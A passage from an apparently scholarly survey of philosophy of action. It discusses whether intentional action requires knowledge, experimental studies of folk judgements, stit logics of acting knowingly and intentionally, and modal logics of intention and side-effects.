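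Kneer makes the bolder claim that the copier does know. A nervous examinee who reliably gives the right answers may know them despite having no confidence in them. Similarly, the copier's belief is justified by his real chance of success, not by his opinion of that chance. Kneer compares four people who all succeed. Donald and John make ten copies, which is fairly easy. Mary and Sally each try to make exactly 57 legible copies from a stack of 100 sheets, which is extremely hard. John and Sally are confident, while Donald and Mary are doubtful. On Kneer's view, both men act intentionally and know what they are doing, while both women are merely lucky and don't know.

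His view gives plausible verdicts about which of them act intentionally. It is less plausible about Donald's knowledge, because Donald can know that he is making ten copies only if he believes it. Kneer replies that a belief held with low confidence is still a belief. But if Donald thinks he will probably fail, we would normally say that he believes he will fail.

### The batter

Shepherd and Carter avoid this difficulty by choosing someone with both skill and confidence. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36% of his official attempts. The average player that year managed 26%. Suppose Pujols intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, swings with superb control and gets it. Shepherd and Carter think he gets the hit intentionally but doesn't know that he is getting it.

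Shepherd and Carter explain this by arguing that intentional action tolerates more risk of failure than knowledge does. On a common view, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is *safe*, meaning true in most nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Pujols would be wrong nearly two times in three, so his belief is not safe. Other theories of knowledge give the same result. If knowledge has to come from a reliable ability to form true beliefs, Shepherd and Carter suggest that the ability must be right closer to 90% of the time. If knowledge requires ruling out the relevant alternatives, Pujols cannot rule out that a fielder will catch the ball.

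Kneer's defence of the copier doesn't help here, since the real chance of success is low. If Pujols only swings intentionally, and the hit is a welcome result, then the same would seem to apply to much of what people do with moderate skill. Shepherd and Carter give the example of Beth, who tries to crack eggs without spilling any and often fails. When she succeeds, it would be strange to say that she didn't do it intentionally. But their view leaves the lower limit vague. They hesitate to say that even the best golfer makes a hole-in-one intentionally, since the odds against a professional making one are about 3,000 to 1.

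Juan Piñeros Glasscock reaches a similar conclusion from a case of gradual change. Sisyphus mops a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier, until he is only moving dirt around. At the start he knows that he is intentionally cleaning the floor. If knowledge must be safe, he can know this at one moment only if he is still intentionally cleaning a moment later. If intentional action always comes with knowledge, he then also knows it at that later moment. Repeating these steps implies that he is still intentionally cleaning the floor at the end, when he is not cleaning it at all. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that at some point Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floor without knowing that he is.

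### Knowledge, belief or probability?

Carlotta Pavese has proposed a weaker condition that allows for risk. Someone who succeeds in doing something intentionally must know of some means that it is *sufficiently likely* to work, and what counts as sufficient can vary with the task. The proposal relies on Sarah Moss's view that a belief about how likely something is can itself be knowledge. An archer may thus know that shooting in a certain way will probably hit the target in normal conditions, even though a gust of wind could easily have spoiled this particular shot. Like the candidate definition, the proposal requires knowledge about the means rather than about what the agent is doing.

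Shepherd and Carter reply with examples of two basketball players. Ticha has a 50% chance of making a shot but thinks it is only 25%. Marcus makes about 35% of his shots but believes that every one is going in. Shepherd and Carter say that both can score intentionally despite their false beliefs about their chances. These examples count against a condition that requires an accurate estimate of one's chances. But if the condition only requires knowing that one's chance is high enough, and 20% is enough in basketball, Ticha can still meet it. Marcus is a harder case, because he would think his shot likely to go in whatever his chances were.

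We can compare possible conditions by applying them all to one proposition, that the act is a means to the agent's end. A condition could require the agent to know this, to believe it truly, to believe it, or just to give it a high enough probability, say 0.3. In one test case, Bob has checked that his insurance policy covers the garage. In another, the policy he checked lapsed last week, but his wife has since insured the garage without telling him, and the money arrives. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor 2023) takes a further case from Katherine Hawley, in which Susie smokes to annoy Joe. He is annoyed by the way she taps her cigarette box whenever she smokes, not by the smoking itself.

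| Case | Knowledge | True belief | Belief | Probability of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob has checked a valid policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob has checked a lapsed policy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sally makes exactly 57 copies | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Susie annoys Joe | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bob thinks payment is 50% likely, and it comes | no | no | no | yes |
| Bob has never thought of insurance | no | no | no | no |

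Requiring knowledge that the act serves the end excludes the Bob who gives payment a 50% chance, even though he gets the money, which is all he can gain from the fire. Requiring belief also excludes him, but admits Susie, who does not seem to annoy Joe intentionally. Requiring true belief excludes Susie but still admits Sally, whose success was a fluke. A condition on probability alone admits all the disputed cases, since Sally and Susie are both confident. Pavese's condition does better because it requires the agent to *know* that the means is likely enough to work. It admits the Bob who gives payment a 50% chance, if that estimate is well founded, and excludes Sally and Susie. It also seems to exclude the Bob with the lapsed policy, because his confidence rests on a document that has nothing to do with the payment.

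### True by luck

Bob's belief about the lapsed policy is a Gettier case, named after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has good reason to think that Jones will get a job, and he has seen Jones put ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, so his belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge.

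In *passer-by*, the luck comes after Bob acts, between the match and the fire. In the lapsed-policy case, he arrives at a true belief about the means by luck before he acts, and the fire then burns the garage and the insurer pays, much as he planned.

Pavese and colleagues think that luck of this kind can defeat intentional action. They argue partly from the case of Susie, whose problem seems to be that she doesn't know how to annoy Joe. They also use Gilbert Ryle's comparison of a clown and a clumsy person, both of whom tumble. Only the clown tumbles intentionally, partly because he knows how to. If intentional action requires knowing how, and a luckily true belief about the means doesn't amount to knowing how, then an agent in a Gettier case about means doesn't act intentionally.

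Setiya, Yuri Cath and Moss disagree, because they think people can act intentionally on such beliefs. Susie's case doesn't settle this, since her belief about the means is false. The case of the lapsed policy is a better test. It seems natural to say that Bob got the insurer's money intentionally, though not quite as he expected.

### What ordinary speakers say

Vekony and colleagues tested whether people think that intentional action requires knowing what one is doing. They ran two online studies with 250 American adults in each. Every participant read one of five stories and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the agent acted intentionally, knew what they were doing and was aware of it. The first study used skilled shots. In one story, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, shoots a basketball just as lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns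 out every sound. The ball goes in, but he can't tell. Across the five stories, the average ratings were 5.1 for acting intentionally, 2.4 for knowledge and 2.2 for awareness. The second study used habits, such as locking the door, and the averages were 4.9 for acting intentionally, 3.3 for knowledge and 3.1 for awareness.

Vekony and colleagues conclude that a majority of people ascribe intentional action without knowledge, but they report average ratings, which don't show how many people agreed. Even among the 133 people in the second study who clearly denied both knowledge and awareness, the average rating for acting intentionally was 4.4, significantly above the midpoint. An Anscombean might object that Andy knew he was shooting and that the only thing he didn't know was that he had scored. That objection doesn't apply to the woman at her door, although some participants may have taken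 "aware" to mean that she was paying attention.

Pavese and colleagues asked about knowledge of the means. Their American participants, also recruited online, read either a version in which the agent's belief was well founded or one in which it was true by luck. They rated statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). In one story, Alvin emails congratulations to the new supervisor. He thinks that Ed got the job and that the address is Ed's, but both are Susan's. In another, an employee who hates cruises picks a number in a lottery for a cruise, hoping to lose. In the well-founded version, he knows that the draw is rigged. A desert guide follows a mirage and happens to find water. A spy must send a signal at exactly four o'clock and trusts a clock that stopped at four the day before. The table gives the average agreement that the agent acted intentionally.

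| Story | Participants | Well-founded belief | True by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 43 | −10 |
| Lottery | 157 | 44 | 2 |
| Mirage | 159 | 28 | −11 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | 44 | 14 |
| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 46 | 12 |

Luck lowered the ratings every time, but this is weaker evidence for a knowledge condition than it looks. In the lottery, mirage and clock stories, only the second group read that the agent had succeeded by luck, and that wording may account for some of the drop. Alvin meant to write to Ed, so participants may have denied that he intentionally emailed Susan for the same reason that Oedipus did not intentionally strike his father. In the clock stories, the average rating stayed above zero even when the spy was lucky, so participants still leaned towards saying that she acted intentionally.

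Pavese and colleagues also found that ratings of knowledge and know-how statistically accounted for part of the effect of luck. This fits their view, but it is hard to tell which judgement influenced which because each participant answered all the questions together. In the first clock story, luck made no clear difference to ratings of whether the spy knew how to send the signal on time. Pavese and colleagues suspected that people were thinking of what she usually knows. When they asked specifically about that Tuesday, luck did make a difference, with average ratings of 46 for the spy with a working clock and 31 for the spy with the stopped one.

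The two sets of experiments are compatible. Someone who locks her door without noticing still knows how to lock it, so people can call her act intentional even though she doesn't know she is doing it, and still care whether an agent knows the means. Kneer mentions preliminary results on what makes people ascribe knowledge. He says people's judgements followed the agent's real chance of success rather than the agent's confidence, but he gives no figures.

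Vekony and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alessandro Lanteri, in which a company chief launches a product without knowing how it will affect the environment. When the product harmed the environment, 58% of participants said that he harmed it intentionally, but when the product helped, only 7% said that he helped it intentionally. Lanteri didn't ask what participants thought the chief knew, and moral disapproval may have affected their answers.

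### Control instead of knowledge

If Pujols gets a hit intentionally without knowing that he is getting one, something other than knowledge must distinguish him from a lottery winner. Shepherd and Carter say that the difference is control, because his practice and skill make success depend less on luck, even though they don't make it likely. Bob Beddor and Pavese had argued in 2021 that control itself requires the relevant knowledge. Carter and Shepherd have since reviewed several such theories and argue that none works. In *Intentional action, knowledge, and the dynamics of control*, Carbonell (2025) compares Beddor and Pavese's theory with another that also attributes loss of control to lack of knowledge.

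John Schwenkler accepts exceptions to Anscombe's claim but thinks they are rare and always have a special explanation. Knowing what one is doing would then be typical of intentional action but not necessary for it, as having a tail is for cats. The example of Beth's eggs makes it doubtful that the exceptions are rare.

Hadisi suggests instead, in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, that intentional action comes in degrees, depending on how much practical knowledge the agent has. This would avoid a sharp line between Pujols and someone who is certain to succeed. But if confidence adds to practical knowledge, John makes his ten copies more intentionally than Donald does, although they do the same thing for the same purpose with the same chance of success.

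## How does a logic of choice separate acting, acting knowingly and acting intentionally?

Stit logic (short for "sees to it that") has separate formulas for acting, acting knowingly and acting intentionally, so we can check which implies which. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed it in the 1980s as a logic of what agents bring about, and others later added states of mind. For example, *From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* (2008) added operators for belief, desire and intention.

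### Seeing to it

The logic represents time as a tree. Each point is a *moment*, with one past but possibly many futures. Each complete path is a *history*, one full course events might take. Whether the insurer will pay can depend on which history occurs, so the logic evaluates statements at a moment on a history.

An agent's options at a moment partition the histories through it into cells, with each history in exactly one cell. To act is to choose a cell, but the agent does not choose among the histories inside it. Suppose the insurer is free to accept or refuse Bob's claim. Three histories then pass through the moment when Bob chooses: he drops the match and the insurer pays, he drops it and the insurer refuses, or he keeps it. The first two form one cell and the third forms another. Stit logic assumes that agents choose independently, so Bob's choice cannot take away any option the insurer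 has at the same moment.

The formula [α]φ, read "α sees to it that φ", is true on a history exactly when φ is true on every history in the same cell. Let b be Bob, g "the garage burns" and i "the insurer pays". If Bob drops the match and the insurer pays, [b]g is true but [b]i is false, because his choice did not rule out the insurer refusing.

Seeing to it that something happens is a strict standard, because the agent's choice must guarantee the result. When Pujols swings, a fielder may still catch the ball, so none of his choices guarantees a hit. If doing something intentionally requires seeing to it, then Pujols does not get hits intentionally.

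In another respect, the standard is too lax. If φ holds on every history through the moment, it holds throughout every cell, so the agent sees to it whatever he does. In *lightning*, suppose the bolt is already unavoidable when Bob drops his match. Then the garage burns on every history, so [b]g is true even though lightning burned it. *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (Bentzen 2009) contrasts this operator, the Chellas stit, with the deliberative stit, which also requires φ to be false on some history through the moment. The deliberative stit correctly implies that Bob did not burn the garage. But it wrongly implies the same if his fire reaches the garage first and lightning would have struck a minute later.

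### Knowingly seeing to it

We add knowledge by linking the moment-history pairs that the agent cannot tell apart. The operator K is then defined as before, with linked pairs in place of compatible worlds, and K[b]g means that Bob knowingly sees to it that the garage burns.

In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) puts two conditions on the links. First, if Bob cannot tell two moments apart, he must have matching options at both. Second, he cannot tell apart the histories within the cell he chooses, so he can know that he is dropping the match but not what the insurer will choose. This means that anything he knows holds throughout his cell, so Kφ implies [b]φ.

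The second condition has an odd consequence in an example from Broersen (2009), *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'*. A man is thrown off a high building and knows as he falls that he is going to hit someone. He survives by landing on that person, whom he kills. The collision happens on every history, so by the formula he knowingly sees to it, but the law does not count it as his act. The definitions of responsibility in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), also by Ramírez Abarca, deal with such cases by requiring that the agent could have knowingly prevented the outcome.

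□φ means that φ holds on every history through the moment, and ◇φ means that it holds on at least one. □Kφ therefore means that Bob knows φ whichever option he takes, so we can use it to describe what he knows before he chooses.

### Broersen's three levels

Jan Broersen's *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) is about intentional action, whereas logicians had mostly studied intention as a standing state of mind. Broersen distinguishes the choice an agent objectively makes ([α]φ), the choice he knows or believes he is making (K[α]φ), and the choice he makes intentionally (I[α]φ). The operator I works like K, but ranges over the pairs compatible with what the agent intends.

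Several principles link the levels:

- I[α]φ implies K[α]φ, so whoever does something intentionally does it knowingly.
- K[α]φ implies [α]φ, because what an agent knows is true.
- Nobody intends both φ and its negation.
- Agents know what they intend and what they do not intend.
- Agents cannot help intending what they know to be settled whatever they do.

Broersen treats a side-effect as something the agent does knowingly but not intentionally. With c for "Alice's car burns", Bob's case would be K[b]c without I[b]c. However, Ramírez Abarca points out that an intention in this logic can leave out a known consequence only if the agent already knows or believes that the consequence holds. Bob's case doesn't meet this condition, because the car is not yet burning and he can still prevent the fire by not using the match.

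The first two principles together imply that nobody fails at what they do intentionally. To allow for failure, Broersen weakens the agent's knowledge to something like belief. If Bob's policy has lapsed without his noticing, he can believe that he is making the insurer pay when he isn't.

Trying is weaker still, because people often try without expecting to succeed. In *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic*, Broersen defines an attempt as a choice that maximises the chance of success, given the agent's beliefs about what others will choose at the same time. If Bob thinks the insurer is 50% likely to pay if he drops the match and certain not to pay if he doesn't, dropping it is an attempt to get paid. But dropping it also maximises the chance that Alice's car burns, so on this definition alone he attempts to burn the car too. The definition also excludes people who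 try clumsily when a better way is open to them.

### Intentions as sets of histories

Bentzen represents a purpose by marking some of each action's possible outcomes as intended, and adds an operator for intending, "iit". If Bob drops the match, the insurer may pay or refuse, and we mark only the outcomes in which it pays. An action can therefore have a purpose that it does not guarantee. But the car burns in all the marked outcomes, so if Bob intends whatever these outcomes have in common, he also intends the car to burn.

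Ramírez Abarca also represents intentions as sets, but he takes them from everything that the agent considers possible before choosing. These sets, called open sets, form a topology, which is a collection that contains the empty set, the whole set, the overlap of any two members and the union of any number of members. Each non-empty open set is an intention about the present choice, and Iφ is true when φ holds throughout at least one of them. Any two non-empty open sets must overlap, so the agent's intentions are consistent. The open sets are the same whichever option the agent takes.

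On this account, α intentionally sees to it that φ when [α]φ ∧ I[α]φ is true, where ∧ means "and". The first part, [α]φ, is needed because an agent can intend to see to something and then not do it.

Four histories are enough for the garage. At moment m₁ Bob's policy covers it and at moment m₂ it does not.

| History | Moment | Bob's choice | g (garage burns) | i (insurer pays) | c (car burns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
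| h₁ | m₁ | drops the match | yes | yes | yes |
| h₂ | m₁ | keeps it | no | no | no |
| h₃ | m₂ | drops the match | yes | no | yes |
| h₄ | m₂ | keeps it | no | no | no |

The actual history is h₁. In the original story, Bob has read his policy and knows that he is at m₁, so before choosing he considers only h₁ and h₂ possible. He intends to be paid, so the open sets are the empty set, {h₁} and {h₁, h₂}. To evaluate I[b]i, we look for a non-empty open set throughout which [b]i is true, and {h₁} is such a set.

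In *other reason* he cannot tell m₁ from m₂. Dropping the match at one is linked to dropping it at the other, and as far as he knows, all four histories are possible. He intends to clear the ground, so the open sets are the empty set, {h₁, h₃} and the set of all four. I[b]i is false because the insurer does not pay on h₃.

| Story | Outcome | [b]φ | K[b]φ | I[b]φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | garage burns | true | true | true |
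| Original | insurer pays | true | true | true |
| Original | car burns | true | true | true |
| *Other reason* | garage burns | true | true | true |
| *Other reason* | insurer pays | true | false | false |
| *Other reason* | car burns | true | true | true |

The logic classifies the money correctly in both stories. It is intentional in the first, while in the second Bob brings it about neither knowingly nor intentionally. In one of Ramírez Abarca's own examples, which has the same structure as the second story, an anaesthetist causes her patient's death by giving him an anaesthetic without knowing that he has just eaten. However, the logic classifies Bob's burning of the car as intentional.

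### Why Bob comes out intending to burn the car

Choosing better open sets would not fix the mistake about the car, because if φ holds throughout an open set and φ implies ψ, then ψ holds throughout it too. Bob therefore intends everything that follows logically from what he intends, and everything he knows beforehand to follow from it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) counts this sort of closure as a defect in a logic of intention.

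Ramírez Abarca accepts it because his agents are ideal reasoners who know every consequence of what they know. He considers someone who wants a tooth filled and is certain that no filling is painless, and he doubts that this person can intend the filling without intending the pain. For sceptics he offers a narrower notion, deliberative intention, which leaves out whatever the agent knew would hold regardless of his choice. This does not help with the car, because Bob knows that it will survive if he keeps the match. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that an agent still deliberatively intends a known consequence unless he already knew that it would hold.

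He also mentions that closure fails if the agent only believes the consequence will follow, where believing something means giving it a probability of 1. Suppose we add a history in which the garage burns, the insurer pays and the car survives, and Bob gives it a probability of zero. If the open set for his intention includes this history, he does not intend the car to burn. But it would be strange if his intention depended on a history to which he gives no chance.

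The logic does allow someone to do a thing knowingly but not intentionally. In Ramírez Abarca's example, a woman threatens to injure your family unless you run over a traffic officer, and you do it without intending his death. Bob can also burn the car knowingly but not intentionally if he has another way to burn the garage. Say he could start the fire at the back, which would destroy the car, or at the front, which would spare it, and the insurer would pay either way. His intention to be paid can then be an open set containing both histories. If he starts the fire at the back, K[b]c is true but I[b]c is false. If he could not have started it at the front, the same intention makes I[b]c true. So Bob counts as intending to burn the car only when he could not have spared it. If the option makes any difference, he should count as intending to burn the car when he could have spared it, and not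 when he couldn't.

### Intentional but lucky

Unlike Broersen, Ramírez Abarca allows an agent to act intentionally without acting knowingly. In his example, Dolokhov hides a coin on a table and Nikolai bets on heads. If the coin is heads up, Nikolai's choice guarantees that he wins. He intends to win, so he wins intentionally, although not knowingly. Ramírez Abarca supports this view with the surveys by Vekony and colleagues, in which people called actions intentional but not knowing. However, those surveys were about skilled shots and habits, whereas Nikolai is only guessing.

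By this formula, he would also win intentionally if he had picked the winning ticket out of a million, provided that the draw had already taken place. If the draw came afterwards, his choice would not guarantee a win, so he would not win intentionally. The logic therefore counts a lucky guesser's win as intentional but not a hit by Pujols. It ignores skill and puts too much weight on whether the facts are already settled.

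Ramírez Abarca is stricter than Michael Bratman about one of Bratman's own cases. Someone plays two difficult video games at once, trying to hit a target in each, and knows that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. He hits the first target. Bratman thinks that he hit it intentionally but did not intend to hit it. If he had intended to, he would also have had to intend to hit the other, and he knew he could not hit both. Ramírez Abarca replies that the player intentionally hit exactly one target, but did not intentionally hit the first one in particular. This keeps the player's intentions consistent, but it is hard to accept that someone can aim at a target, hit it through skill and not hit it intentionally.

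### The grades of a guilty mind

American criminal law has several grades of *mens rea*, or guilty mind, which Broersen orders by the excuses they leave open. Someone accused of causing harm purposefully can plead that he had no bad intentions, but this is no defence against a charge of causing it knowingly. A charge of recklessness also rules out the excuse that he was not sure what would happen, and a charge of negligence the excuse that he did not realise what he was risking. Under strict liability, no excuse about his state of mind counts. Broersen's 2009 paper left out the purposeful grade because its logic had no operator for intention. His 2011 paper covered it, and Ramírez Abarca later proposed a formula for every grade. The table applies them to the burning of Alice's car. In it, d is "the match drops", r is a reasonable person and B stands for Bob's beliefs.

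| Grade | Formula |
|---|---|
| Purposefully | K[b]c ∧ I[b]c |
| Knowingly | K[b]c |
| Recklessly | [b]d ∧ □([b]d → c) ∧ B◇([b]d → c) |
| Negligently | [b]d ∧ □Kᵣ([b]d → c) |
| Strict liability | [b]c ∧ ◇[b](not c) |

The full formulas also require that burning the car is forbidden and, except under strict liability, that Bob is aware of this beforehand. For negligence, the formula requires r to be aware of it, rather than Bob.

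The formulas rank the grades sensibly, but they misjudge some cases. Since I[b]c is true in the original story, they classify Bob as burning the car purposefully, whereas the law would treat him as doing so knowingly. The formula for purpose also requires knowledge, so it excludes Ashton's assassin, who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) likewise assigns less blame to someone who intends an outcome without knowing that they are bringing it about than to someone who knowingly brings it about without intending it. On that ranking, a successful long shot would be less blameworthy than a foreseen side-effect.

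The formula for recklessness has a different fault. Its last part is meant to express Bob's awareness of the risk, but he can satisfy it without ever having noticed the car. The arrow is a material conditional, so it is true on any history where Bob keeps the match, because [b]d is false there. Bob therefore only has to believe that he could keep the match. Replacing the conditional with "Bob drops the match *and* the car burns" would avoid this.

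### Does the intention produce the choice?

The candidate definition requires that the intention cause the act, but the formula [b]i ∧ I[b]i means only that Bob's choice guarantees payment and that he intends to bring payment about. In the earlier example where Bob knows that a fire will bring him both insurance money and a cleared vegetable plot, both results hold on h₁ and neither holds on h₂. The histories, cells, links and open sets can be the same whether he burns the garage for the money or for the plot. Every formula then has the same truth value in both cases, so no formula can show which result he acted for.

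In Ramírez Abarca's models, Bob has the same intentions whether he drops the match or keeps it. The intention could still come before the choice and cause it. But to say that it did, we would want to know at least what Bob would have done without it. We can add a moment at which he lacks the intention, but he has both options there too, and the model does not specify which he would take.

We could add a rule that determines which option an agent takes given his intentions. Bentzen considers the objection that such a rule might govern people's choices, which would then be determined. He answers that his models are meant to represent free agents, and that free will requires indeterminism. So the models lack a link between intention and choice partly by design. Still, a cause need not determine its effect, and a model could include a rule that an intention makes a choice more likely.

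Without such a link, an action can count as intentional even when it satisfies the agent's intention only by accident. In *other reason*, Bob has long intended to get money out of the insurer. Ramírez Abarca could reply that this is not an intention about what Bob is doing now. But suppose that Bob drops the match with one hand to clear the ground, while with the other he sends the insurer a false claim for a stolen bicycle. The insurer rejects the claim but, to Bob's surprise, pays for the garage. Bob intended at that moment to make the insurer pay, and what he did guaranteed that it would. By the formula, he made the insurer pay intentionally, although the payment did not result from his plan.

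In this logic, whether Bob burns the garage intentionally in *nerves* depends on how we draw the cells. If the history on which the match slips shares a cell with histories on which he keeps hold of it, [b]g is false and he does not burn the garage intentionally. If we treat the opening of his hand as one of his options, [b]g and I[b]g are both true and he does. So we have to decide whether the slip is a choice before we can build the model.

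Ramírez Abarca also sketches a definition for plans with several steps, such as fetching the car keys and then turning them in the ignition. An agent intentionally sees to it that φ if he has a plan for some end, takes the step that the plan prescribes and knows that φ is an effect of that step. This is closer to the candidate definition because it connects the choice to an end. But it makes every known effect of the step intentional, including the burning of Alice's car. It also requires only that the choice agree with the plan, so Bob could meet it even if he took the step for some other reason.

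## How can someone intend an outcome without intending everything it brings with it?

Most logicians, unlike Ramírez Abarca, hold that a patient can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. The standard source for the example is Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Bratman's work on planning explains why this view is plausible. People who intend something look for a way to do it, rule out options that would prevent it, and usually try to bring it about. The patient does all of this for the filling, but she does not look for ways to make sure that it hurts, and she would gladly accept an injection to numb the pain.

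She can't treat the trip to the dentist in the same way. If she believes she must go there to get the filling, it is irrational for her to intend the filling without intending to go. So a logic of intention should require her to intend the means but not the side-effects. This is difficult because, as far as she knows, she cannot have the filling without both the trip and the pain.

### Why an ordinary operator makes her intend the pain

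Suppose we treat intention as we treated knowledge, so that an agent intends whatever is true in every world of a given set. Let Con be the set of worlds in which everything she intends comes about, and let Dox be the set of worlds compatible with her beliefs.

1. She intends the filling, so she gets it in every world in Con.
2. She believes that the filling will hurt, so in every world in Dox where she gets it, she is in pain.
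3. Every world in Con is also in Dox.
4. So she is in pain in every world in Con, which means that she intends the pain.

The third step is the doubtful one, but Beddor and Goldstein explain in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* why it is hard to give up. If we replace "is in pain" with "goes to the dentist", the same argument correctly implies that she intends to go. If we instead require only that Con and Dox overlap, she need not intend the pain, but she need not intend to go to the dentist either. However, the third step also has the absurd consequence that people intend everything they believe, including that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476.

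The operator obeys four closure principles:

- *Logical entailment.* If φ logically entails ψ, whoever intends φ intends ψ.
- *Known entailment.* Whoever intends φ and knows that φ implies ψ intends ψ.
- *Logical equivalence.* If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, whoever intends one intends the other.
- *Known equivalence.* Whoever intends φ and knows that φ is true exactly when ψ is intends ψ.

The equivalence principles are weaker than the entailment principles, since they apply only when the implication runs both ways. The dentist example counts against the principle for known entailment. Beddor and Goldstein give two examples against the principle for logical entailment. William III intended to avoid war with France but not to avoid *nuclear* war with France, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. The police intend to arrest whoever committed the murder, but they don't intend there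 to have been a murder.

As with knowledge, we can set William's case aside by imagining an ideal reasoner. But even a patient who reasons perfectly does not intend the pain.

### Goals that need not last

Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, preference, action and time. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives a simplified version with three stages. Bel means "the agent believes", Pref means "the agent prefers" and F means "at some time from now on".

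- The agent has φ as an *achievement goal* if she believes that φ is false now and prefers that it eventually be true: Pref Fφ ∧ Bel(not φ).
- An achievement goal is a *persistent goal* if she keeps it until she believes either that φ is true or that it never will be.
- She *intends* φ if φ is a persistent goal that she believes she will achieve by an action of her own.

The patient prefers whatever is true in all the worlds she prefers, and all these worlds are compatible with her beliefs. The earlier proof therefore applies to preference. If she is not in pain yet, and believes that the filling will hurt whenever she gets it, then being in pain is one of her achievement goals.

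Only the second stage can distinguish the filling, which the patient intends, from the pain, which she does not. Suppose the dentist tells her about an injection that prevents the pain for half the people he treats. She keeps the filling as a goal but drops the pain, even though she believes neither that she is already in pain nor that she never will be. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, so she did not intend it.

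But suppose there is no injection, and she goes on believing that the filling will hurt until it does. Then she never drops the goal, and the pain passes all three stages, so she intended it from the start. Whether she intends the pain when she books the appointment thus depends on whether she will later hear about an injection. It would make more sense to ask what she *would* do if she heard about one.

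Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, say that closure, the principle that an agent who intends an outcome also intends what it implies, cannot be derived even if the agent always believes that the implication holds. One reason is that nobody has the goal of achieving what they believe is already true. A patient who arrives with toothache therefore does not intend to be in pain, but this reason doesn't apply to a patient whose tooth does not hurt yet. Herzig and Lorini then propose a different definition, on which an agent intends an achievement goal if she believes that others won't bring it about without her. This seems to make the problem worse, because the second patient expects the pain and knows that nobody will cause it unless she turns up.

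### Listing what the agent intends

An operator that means "true in every world of a given set" belongs to a *normal* modal logic. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, argue that intention needs a different kind of logic. In the simplest non-normal logic, we list the propositions that the agent intends and treat each as the set of worlds where it is true. "She intends φ" is true if the set for φ is on the list. A dental patient's list can therefore include getting the filling without including the pain that comes with it.

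But a bare list is too permissive. The patient's list could also leave out the trip to the dentist, and someone's list could contain "I ski at Zermatt and Chamonix" but not "I ski at Chamonix". We can add rules to prevent this, but then we need a reason for them to cover the trip and not the pain.

The list still treats logically equivalent sentences alike, because they are true in the same worlds. Singh says in *Intentions* that no possible-worlds framework can tell logically equivalent propositions apart. He thinks that closure under logical entailment may be acceptable for designing artificial agents, though not for describing people. A designer judges an agent from outside, by what its possible actions would bring about. Whatever follows logically from the agent's aim is true wherever the aim is achieved, so no result could show that the agent aimed at one and not the other. This argument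 does not extend to the dentist, because a painless filling is logically possible, and we could offer the patient one and see whether she takes it.

### Intentions as answers to a question

Beddor and Goldstein keep the ordinary operator and the third step of the proof, but add a second condition. Forming an intention settles the question of what to do, which they model as a *decision problem*, a partition of worlds into the courses of action that the agent is deciding between. A proposition is *defined* on the problem if the worlds where it is true make up one or more whole cells of the partition. The agent intends φ if φ is true throughout Con and is defined on her decision problem.

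Three worlds are enough to apply this to the garage.

| World | Match | Garage | Alice's car |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Bob drops it | burns | burns |
| w₂ | Bob drops it | burns | survives |
| w₃ | Bob keeps it | survives | survives |

Bob is sure that a fire would destroy the car, so he rules out w₂. Dox is {w₁, w₃} and Con is {w₁}. He is deciding whether to drop the match, so the cells of his decision problem are {w₁, w₂} and {w₃}. The garage burns in w₁ and w₂, which make up a whole cell, so he intends to burn it. He does not intend to burn the car, even though it burns throughout Con, because it burns only in w₁, which is only part of a cell.

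To ensure that agents intend the means, Beddor and Goldstein add a "Causal Constraint". If φ is defined on the decision problem and the agent believes that ψ is a necessary means to φ, then ψ must be defined on it too. So a patient who is deciding whether to have a filling must also be deciding whether to go to the dentist. They impose no such constraint for side-effects, because seriously considering a possibility takes effort and, unlike considering the means, considering side-effects does not make success more likely.

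But people often consider side-effects. Beddor and Goldstein imagine a drinker who thinks about the hangover and decides to drink anyway. If her options are "buy alcohol, drink and have a hangover" and "do none of these", the hangover is defined on her decision problem and she intends it. Bob would likewise have intended to burn the car if he had stopped to think about Alice.

Beddor and Goldstein suggest a repair, which they offer only as a proof of concept. Of the acts the drinker is considering, we keep only those she believes will help cause the satisfaction of her desires, all things considered. Buying alcohol and drinking pass this test, but having a hangover does not. We then put two worlds in the same cell if they agree on whether she buys and whether she drinks. The hangover is no longer defined on the problem, so she does not intend it. If the repair is right, though, her desires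 and her beliefs about causes explain why she doesn't intend the hangover, and the partition only reflects them.

### Equivalent outcomes, only one of them intended

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün argue that Beddor and Goldstein's theory still imposes too much closure on intention. In their examples, the agent knows that two propositions are equivalent but intends only one of them.

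- A man will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the risk to 50%. By agreeing to it, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance. He does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance.
- A citizen intends to pay her taxes. The monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so her taxes are paid exactly when her paid taxes go on ceremonies. She knows this, but she need not intend her money to go on ceremonies.

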